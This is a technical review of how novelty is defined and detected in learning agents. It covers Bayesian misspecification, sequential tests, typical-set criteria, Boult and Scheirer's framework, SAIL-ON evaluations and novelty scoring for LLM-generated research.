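In the simplest case, the hypotheses are strings and the learner reads the observed string from left to right. Suppose the known hypotheses are 000, 010 and 011. These form a prefix tree, in which strings share a path until they first differ. All three share the first 0, 000 splits off at the second symbol, and 010 and 011 separate at the third.

| Observed string | Left after one symbol | Left after two | Left after three | Verdict | Sample complexity |
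|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 000, 010, 011 | 010, 011 | 011 | known | 3 |
| 001 | 000, 010, 011 | 000 | none | novel | 3 |
| 100 | none | | | novel | 1 |

After the learner reads the first two symbols of 001, the only known hypothesis left is 000. If it assumed its list was complete, it could stop there and wrongly answer "000". To allow for novelty, it has to read the last symbol as well.

Verifying that a string matches a known one requires checking every symbol, but a single mismatch is enough to rule the match out. So an endless string can prove novel after a few symbols, though no finite number of symbols can verify it. If the known set is finite, the process of ruling out its members always ends. If it is infinite, a program may never finish checking them one by one, unless the set has some structure it can use instead. For example, a program can recognize an even binary number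 from its last digit without comparing it with other even numbers.

Sample complexity also depends on the order in which the learner compares symbols. If two strings of length *L* differ in *K* places and the order is random, the average number of comparisons needed to tell them apart is (*L* + 1)/(*K* + 1). Strings of 100 symbols that differ in one place take about 50 comparisons, and strings that differ in ten places take about 9. (The published distribution stops one comparison too early. It gives zero probability to finding the difference last, which happens a third of the time with 000 and 001.)

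### A learner with the wrong coins

Random observations rarely make a hypothesis impossible, so the learner has to work with probabilities. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that the probability of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.6. The true probability is 0.9, and 30 flips produce 27 heads.

A Bayesian learner compares its hypotheses by how probable they make the data. Each head multiplies the odds favoring a heads rate of 0.6 over 0.5 by 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds are now about 70 to 1, and the learner is almost 99 percent sure that the rate is 0.6. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the odds are more than a million to one.

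The learner's set of hypotheses is misspecified, meaning it leaves out the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that beliefs then concentrate near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) points out that the nearest hypothesis may be of little use, especially if the data contain outliers. Collecting more data does not help. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the influence of the learner's initial beliefs fades as data accumulate, so a wrong model is more troublesome than wrong initial beliefs.

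A Bayesian learner can even become certain of one hypothesis when all its hypotheses are equally wrong, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. In 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100 about a third of the time. Each extra head or tail multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a difference of 100 turns even odds into more than 10¹⁷ to 1. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) concludes that checking a model requires a step outside Bayesian updating.

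### How many flips it takes

One such check compares the known hypotheses with an alternative. In the example with a true rate of 0.9, the average evidence for 0.9 over 0.6, the nearer hypothesis, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits per flip

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. After 27 heads in 30 flips, the odds are about 890 to 1 in favour of a heads probability of 0.9 over 0.6. The evidence against 0.5 grows faster, at 0.53 bits per flip, so the number of flips needed to rule out both 0.5 and 0.6 depends on 0.6, which is closer to 0.9.

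No test can do much better. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that are certain to reject the known set eventually if the truth lies outside it, and that wrongly reject it with probability at most α. If the observations are independent, they prove that

average number of observations ≥ log₂(1/α) / (divergence from the truth to the nearest known hypothesis)

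With α at 0.001, the bound is about 30.5 flips. If the true rate were 0.61 instead of 0.9, it would be about 33,000. Telling the two known coins apart can also take longer than recognizing a new one. If the true rate is 0.6, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of 0.6 over 0.5 takes about 340 flips.

However, the calculation of 0.33 bits used the rate 0.9, and if the learner already had 0.9 on its list, the coin would not be novel. The learner can instead average the probability of the data over all rates from 0 to 1. After 36 heads in 40 flips, this average is about 1,000 times the probability of the data under the rate 0.6, so not knowing the rate adds about ten flips. If the learner declares novelty when the odds pass 1,000 to 1 against both known coins, the probability that it ever wrongly flags a known coin is at most 1 in 1,000, however many flips it watches. Agrawal and colleagues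 also give conditions under which a test can match their bound as α approaches 0 without knowing the truth.

Even this learner needs a specified family of alternatives, here coins with independent flips and a constant probability of heads. It would never classify a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails as novel, because no coin in that family fits the flips better than the fair coin.

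### The typical-set test

Prijatelj and colleagues want to detect novelty without naming an alternative at all. Their criterion uses surprisal, the logarithm (to base 2) of 1 divided by an outcome's probability. Entropy is the average surprisal a hypothesis predicts. A sequence is typical of a hypothesis if its actual surprisal per symbol is within a tolerance of the entropy, and observations that are atypical of every hypothesis count as novel. (The published definition of sample complexity omits a minus sign, so it would require probabilities above 1 for long sequences.)

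The table applies this to a long run of flips with 90 percent heads. The last column gives the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the observed frequencies and each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Predicted surprisal per flip (bits) | Actual surprisal per flip (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the run is atypical of 0.6, so the test rejects that hypothesis. It cannot reject 0.5, because a fair coin gives every sequence of *t* flips the same probability, 2^(−*t*), which makes every sequence perfectly typical, even one that is all heads. If the learner must reject both hypotheses with this test before declaring novelty, it will never do so, even though its own Bayesian odds against 0.5 are enormous.

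Prijatelj and colleagues suggest a practical shortcut of testing only the hypothesis on which the learner's beliefs have converged. This avoids the problem here, because that hypothesis is 0.6 and it fails the test. But the shortcut does not help if the fair coin is the nearest hypothesis, for example because it is the only one.

The full definition also requires a hypothesis to be within a permitted dissimilarity of the observations, and the learner can reject the whole set of hypotheses if every member is too dissimilar. With relative entropy as the measure and a tolerance of 0.1 bits, both 0.5 and 0.6 fail. The dissimilarity condition can therefore rule out a fair coin, which the typical set cannot do.

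The paper nevertheless describes the two checks as equivalent, although they are not equivalent for the fair coin in its illustration. It also proposes a threshold of −log₂ *q* for the relative entropy, where *q* is the probability the learner requires for falsification. In the illustration *q* is 0.6, so the threshold is about 0.74 bits, and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time would still pass as fair. If *q* were below one half, the threshold would exceed 1 bit, and even an endless run of heads would pass.

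A fixed tolerance also has to allow for the number of flips. At 0.1 bits, the learner rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the share of heads is below about 32 percent or above 68 percent. With a fair coin, the share has a 34 percent chance of falling outside this range after ten flips, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance after a hundred. Prijatelj and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a "warm up" period for this reason.

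Relative entropy also depends on what the learner counts. The alternating coin produces half heads and half tails, so counting single tosses gives a relative entropy of zero from a fair coin. Counting consecutive pairs gives 1 bit, because only "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" occur. More generally, if each symbol depends on at most the previous *L*, the probabilities of all sequences of length *L* + 1 are enough to identify the process. But the learner must choose *L* before it knows what the new process is like.

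### What the theorems prove

The results for strings are proved for exact observations that the learner can compare symbol by symbol. The later theorems concern random processes, and they assume that:

- there are finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite description
- a program could generate the observations from these descriptions, given a supply of random bits
- the process is stationary, so its probabilities do not change over time
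- it is ergodic, so a single long sequence is enough to learn those probabilities

According to one theorem, if observations are independent and come from a process in the known set, the number of observations until the learner is sufficiently sure of a hypothesis has a finite average and finite higher moments. This conclusion is sound, because the chance that a wrong hypothesis is still competitive falls exponentially with the number of observations. However, the published formula cannot be used to calculate the average directly, because its right-hand side depends on the number of observations it is supposed to give.

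A companion theorem claims the same finiteness when the truth lies outside the known set, which is the case that matters for novelty. Its proof relies on the typical-set test, and the fair coin is a counterexample. If the only hypothesis is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.9, the test never rejects the hypothesis, so the number of flips is infinite. The proof shows only that the surprisal of a sequence of a given length has finite moments, which does not bound the number of flips. Adding the dissimilarity condition does not fix the theorem as stated, because the permitted dissimilarity is set to zero. After one flip the frequencies are 100 percent and 0 percent, so the learner would reject the fair-coin hypothesis even if the coin were fair.

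The assumption of stationarity excludes a common kind of novelty, a change partway through a trial, as in SAIL-ON. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 for 1,000 flips and 0.9 for the next 100. About 63 percent of all 1,100 flips are heads, so the relative entropy from 0.6 is only about 0.002 bits per flip, compared with 0.33 bits per flip over the last 100 alone. A learner that pools all its data would miss the change, so it also needs a rule for when to restart its count.

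### Action, regret and new hypotheses

The general structure allows several spaces that affect each other, but Prijatelj and colleagues limit their study to a learner whose outputs do not influence what it observes. Their theory therefore cannot represent how a learner's actions affect how quickly it can recognize novelty. The robot that always fetches its key, for example, makes the same observations whether or not the door is locked, so more observations will not help it tell the difference unless it tries something else.

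Regret does not appear in the theory either, and the number of observations needed to detect a novelty is no guide to its importance. Suppose a learner's only hypothesis is a heads rate of 0.6, and it bets one pound on heads at every flip, at even odds. If the true rate is 0.9, heads is still the right bet, so the novelty causes no regret. If the true rate is 0.4, the learner ends up 40 pence worse off per flip on average than if it had bet on tails. By the bound above, the harmless novelty takes about 30 flips to recognize and the harmful one about 85, because 0.4 is closer to 0.6 than 0.9 is.

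*Mutual Information Surprise* also takes an information-based approach, but it includes a policy for changing how a system samples its surroundings after a surprise. Prijatelj and colleagues stop when the learner has ruled out its hypotheses and leave learning a new one to future research. Their typical-set test still gives a clue about where to look. The run with 90 percent heads is more probable under the 0.6 hypothesis than a typical run would be, which suggests that the coin favours heads, as the hypothesis predicts, but more strongly.

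## Whether the framework is too abstract to use

Prijatelj and colleagues could prove theorems about novelty because they fixed what the hypotheses were and how the data arose. Boult and Scheirer's framework fixes neither, which invites the objection that it is too abstract to use. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. A definition of novelty is usable only if someone who has it can work out whether a given case is novel.
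2. The framework leaves the spaces, the perceptual operator, the dissimilarity functions, the thresholds and the regret functions to its user.
3. Even after the user has chosen all of these, only an oracle can establish world novelty.
4. So the framework decides no case by itself, and outside a simulator even a completed theory may not decide one.

This objection is reconstructed from several works, and the framework's defenders accept much of it. Boult and Scheirer make the thresholds depend on the task and the user, and they leave judgements of world novelty to an oracle. Scheirer calls choosing a threshold for regret a challenge. He also warns that a test is under-defined unless its designers describe everything they count as known. Similarly, Prijatelj and colleagues say their simplified version works only if the chosen space and measure "capture the novelty of interest". The requirement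 that a usable definition must settle whether a given case is novel does not come from these works, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

### How one threshold changes the winner

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of CartPole. Gravity is 9.8 in 40 trials, 10.1 in another 40 and 12 in the last 20. The evaluator stops updating the record after the ordinary episodes and uses the difference in gravity as D_world. Two agents estimate gravity from how fast the pole tips. The sensitive agent flags both 10.1 and 12, while the relaxed agent flags only 12.

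| δ_world | Novel trials | Sensitive agent | Relaxed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 100% correct | 60% correct, 40 misses |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60% correct, 40 false alarms | 100% correct |

The trials and the agents' answers are the same in both rows. An evaluator who saw the answers before choosing the threshold could make either agent win.

A poor choice can also harm an agent in operation. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2022) describe an underwater vehicle whose software came from a simulator in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*. In the simulator, every change in the vehicle's readings meant a real change in its state, but in the sea many different readings can mean the same state. The software may therefore keep reporting discrepancies and replanning while the vehicle drifts off course. The remedy was to group readings into bounding boxes, which in the framework's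 terms makes D_obs zero for any two readings in the same box.

### A template for theories

Boult and Scheirer can reply that they offered a template for theories rather than a single theory, so someone has to fill it in before anyone can use it to decide what is novel. The definition of an MDP also leaves the rewards unspecified, and nobody can look for the best policy until someone supplies them. The demand that a usable definition give answers without added details is too strong, because MDPs would fail it too.

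The need for an oracle is also less of a problem than it sounds. In a simulator, the evaluator can read every variable and so can serve as the oracle. At the dog flap, a person can serve as the oracle for species by looking in the kitchen, but only after the flap has let the animal in.

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, supports part of this reply. He notes that scientific theories are normally too abstract to test directly. Chemists could not test the atomic theory until they added claims about which atoms make up particular molecules. But he expects a theory to impose constraints from the start. Even without those claims, the atomic theory implied that chemical reactions only rearrange atoms. Langley criticizes cognitive architectures, which are general designs for intelligent systems, for imposing too few constraints, and notes that one prominent model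 doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals.

Langley does not discuss Boult and Scheirer's framework, but the same test applies to it. The framework places no limits on the agent's internal state or how it learns. That is reasonable because a theory of what novelty is does not need to explain learning, but it means the framework has to be useful in some other way.

Boult and Scheirer answer that filling in the framework's definitions for a specific problem exposes hidden assumptions. Anyone who writes down D_world for CartPole must decide whether a different starting angle makes a different world, which is easy to overlook when planning to "test robustness". Boult and Scheirer report that formalizing CartPole raised unexpected issues and led to new predictions and experiments. This is believable, but they didn't need a theory of novelty to get their most surprising result, the agent's tolerance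 of wrong assumptions about gravity and push strength. They got it by running the agent in altered worlds and recording its reward.

They also claim that the framework provides a common language, but the use of "nuisance novelty" is evidence against this. They define the term by a disagreement between world regret and observation regret. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) cites the framework for the term but uses it for novelty that does not affect performance, although Alspector is one of the framework's authors. Scheirer links it to detectors that are too sensitive. Other SAIL-ON researchers, as earlier sections described, use it for whatever is irrelevant to the task. If even the framework's authors don't keep to the definition, the definition has not yet reduced confusion.

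SAIL-ON's evaluations also didn't need most of the framework. The metrics that Holder and colleagues list require the time the novelty began, the agent's reports and the task scores, but no dissimilarity function. The program sorted novelties using its hierarchy of eight types, which led to T-SAL rather than to Boult and Scheirer's definitions. Even so, Molineaux and colleagues, who developed T-SAL, grant that definitions based on an agent's experience can show how prepared that agent is for new challenges.

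### A definition that a program can check

One SAIL-ON team used a definition that its agent could apply. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, keep the earlier Polycraft agent's test, whether the agent can derive something from its knowledge, and then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans:

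- Prohibitive: no plan based on the old knowledge completes the task, but some plan that uses the novelty does.
- Obstructive: an action that the agent knows how to carry out now fails.
- Beneficial: knowledge of the novelty allows a shorter plan than any the agent had.
- Nuisance: knowledge of the novelty allows no shorter plan.

Suppose a new character called a supplier appears in the pogo stick task, and the agent's shortest plan has 60 steps. The evaluator can classify the supplier without choosing a threshold by running a planner again with the facts about the supplier added. If the new shortest plan has 45 steps, the supplier is beneficial. If every plan that involves the supplier takes 62 steps, it is a nuisance.

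Even this definition would not answer the objection in the general case, because no procedure in first-order logic can always establish that a fact does *not* follow from a knowledge base. The search for a proof may never end. This need not matter in a gridworld with a limited number of objects. The larger drawback is that the definition needs an agent with explicit knowledge and a planner. By deciding what the agent could represent, its designers made the choices that Boult and Scheirer leave open, and Goel and colleagues call this repertoire a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. The simple CartPole agent has no knowledge base, so the categories don't apply to it.

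### What follows before anyone makes a choice

The comparison with MDPs is fair only if the framework also offers results that hold for every choice its users make. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor *g* below 1, a single policy is best from every state, and a simple procedure finds its values. Starting from any guess, the procedure repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and *g* times the expected value of the next state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most *g*. With *g* at 0.9 and a first guess that is off by 10, the error falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds, whatever the states and rewards are.

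| Formalism | The user supplies | What then holds in every case |
|---|---|---|
| open set recognition | samples, a radius, scores that decay with distance | some threshold brings open space risk to zero |
| MDP | states, actions, transitions, rewards, *g* below 1 | a best policy exists and a known procedure finds it |
| theory of novelty | spaces, operator, dissimilarities, thresholds, regrets | more experience never creates novelty, if the functions stay fixed |

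The 2021 paper proves no theorems, and the entry in the last row follows simply from taking a minimum. Another result follows almost as easily. The state recognition function *f* takes only the observation and the agent's internal state, so if two world states produce the same observation, an agent in the same internal state must give the same verdict on both. Suppose a raccoon is a world novelty and a dog is not. If one in five of the animals that produce a certain picture is a raccoon and the rest are dogs, an agent that judges by the picture alone is wrong about at least 20 percent of them. If half are raccoons, it is wrong about half.

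Boult and Scheirer predict that novelty will cause more difficulty where the world and the observation differ. This bound supports their prediction for detection and quantifies the difficulty. The prediction fails for handling in their example of the unobserved second cart, where an agent that ignores the change loses nothing.

A stronger form of the objection is therefore that very little follows from the framework until someone completes it. The 2025 theorems don't answer this objection, because they depend on added assumptions such as a finite set of hypotheses. But Boult and colleagues found in their review of open set recognition that theorems alone don't make a formalism useful.

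### Predicting how hard a novelty will be

A more productive theory would help most with predicting difficulty. An evaluator who wants a fair test needs to know in advance which novelties are easy and which are hard. Boult and Scheirer wrote that their CartPole study showed how to develop better measures for predicting this, but SAIL-ON ended without such a measure. Holder and colleagues include two related findings among the program's lessons: no clear set of variables determines how difficult a task is, and difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

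As groundwork, Doctor and colleagues had distinguished complexity from difficulty. Complexity describes the space of possibilities in a domain, and difficulty is the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists without any agent, and an extrinsic part, which covers the agent's performance, planning and skills. They argue that a measure based on only one of these would be skewed.

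The intrinsic part of complexity grows with the number of objects, agents, relations and so on. By that measure, a hidden second cart makes CartPole more complex, even though the task is no harder. Doctor and colleagues allow for this with a separate "task solution space" containing only what is relevant to the task. But an evaluator who could list everything relevant before the test would already have solved much of the problem.

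Alspector's proposal is more definite. It measures difficulty by how much an agent's internal representation must change, using the lengths of compressed descriptions. One version is

representation edit distance = (length after adaptation − length before) / length after adaptation

If the old solution takes 900 bits and the new one 1,000, the result is 0.1. Ideally, each length would be that of the shortest possible program, but no algorithm can compute that length in general, so Alspector suggests using ordinary file compression instead.

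Subtracting lengths misses some edits. If the cart's mass changes from 1 to 9, the agent replaces one digit with another, so the length stays about the same and the distance is about zero. If a door no longer needs a key, the new solution may be shorter, which would make the distance negative. Counting the actual edits would fix both faults, but the number of edits doesn't measure how hard they are to find. HYDRA recovered fully when the cart became ten times heavier and not at all when gravity became eight times as strong, though each change affects a single number in its model.

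Alspector also wants to divide the distance by the agent's prior knowledge plus its experience, but the approximation of prior knowledge reverses its definition. Prior knowledge is defined as the share of the solution that the initial agent already explains. If the agent starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits it needs, that share should be about 0.9. The approximate formula gives 0.1 because it subtracts the 900 bits from the 1,000.

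A more basic limit is that the measure requires a solution that works after the novelty appears. An evaluator who designed the change may have one, but if nobody planned the change, its difficulty can be measured only after somebody has found a solution. Alspector left the theoretical justification and the experiments to future research.

No single measure of difficulty could be right for every agent, since stronger pushes severely hurt HYDRA's performance but not that of the simple look-ahead agent. For now, evaluators can run several agents on a novelty and report how much performance each one loses. This measures difficulty only for those agents, and only after they have been tested.

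### When nobody knows what the agent has experienced

An evaluator can record everything an agent experiences when it learns from scratch in a simulator. CVPR's *Open-World Vision*, an overview of a computer vision workshop, describes a shift toward pretraining models on massive amounts of web data. An evaluator rarely knows what a record of such a model's experience should contain.

It is also unclear what counts as having encountered something. In one of SAIL-ON's chess examples, captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay. Some published chess variants also let captured pieces return, and a language model has probably read their rules without playing such a game. The change is novel if the world state covers only games, but it may be familiar if the world state also covers documents. Under Goel and colleagues' definition, the rule would not be novel if the model could derive it from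 what it had read.

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing a record small enough to inspect. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares each of an agent's attempts at a machine learning task with its earlier ones. An embedding model turns every attempt into a vector, and four scores measure how far the new vector is from the old ones. The paper compares these scores with human judgements.

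The scores can disagree even though the record is fully known. Suppose a new attempt has a distance of 0.1 from one earlier attempt and 0.9 from three others. The nearest distance, 0.1, suggests a near repeat, but the average distance is 0.7. Another score links the new attempt to every sufficiently similar earlier one and treats many links as a sign of low novelty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* concludes that this captures "the wrong notion of novelty", because an attempt with many links may combine earlier ones creatively, as the red ball does after the red cube and the blue ball.

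*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) assesses "qualified novelty", meaning novelty relative to the papers its system retrieved for each query, because comparing machine-written theories with the whole scientific literature was impractical. The framework's one general result, that a larger record can only remove novelty, is useful here because the retrieved papers are part of the literature. With a fixed dissimilarity function and threshold, a theory that is familiar relative to the retrieved papers is also familiar relative to the whole literature, but one that seems novel may match a paper the search missed. A theory that is familiar relative to the retrieved papers may still be novel relative to the model's training data, which may lack some of those papers.

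Human judges have incomplete records too. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a system that generates and tests hypotheses. Experts rated 88 percent of 25 hypotheses from one dataset as novel. A literature search across all the datasets found that about 40 percent of the statistically significant hypotheses were absent from earlier peer-reviewed work on the same tasks. The samples differ, so the gap does not prove that the experts were wrong. The two figures also measure novelty against different records, because the experts relied on what they knew and the search relied on published work.

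An evaluator can also invent a change after a model's training, for example by shuffling the names of ten computer commands. There are about 3.6 million ways to do this, so the exact shuffle is unlikely to be in the training data. However, the data probably contain many other renamed commands, so the new shuffle counts as familiar if D_world treats all renamings as similar.
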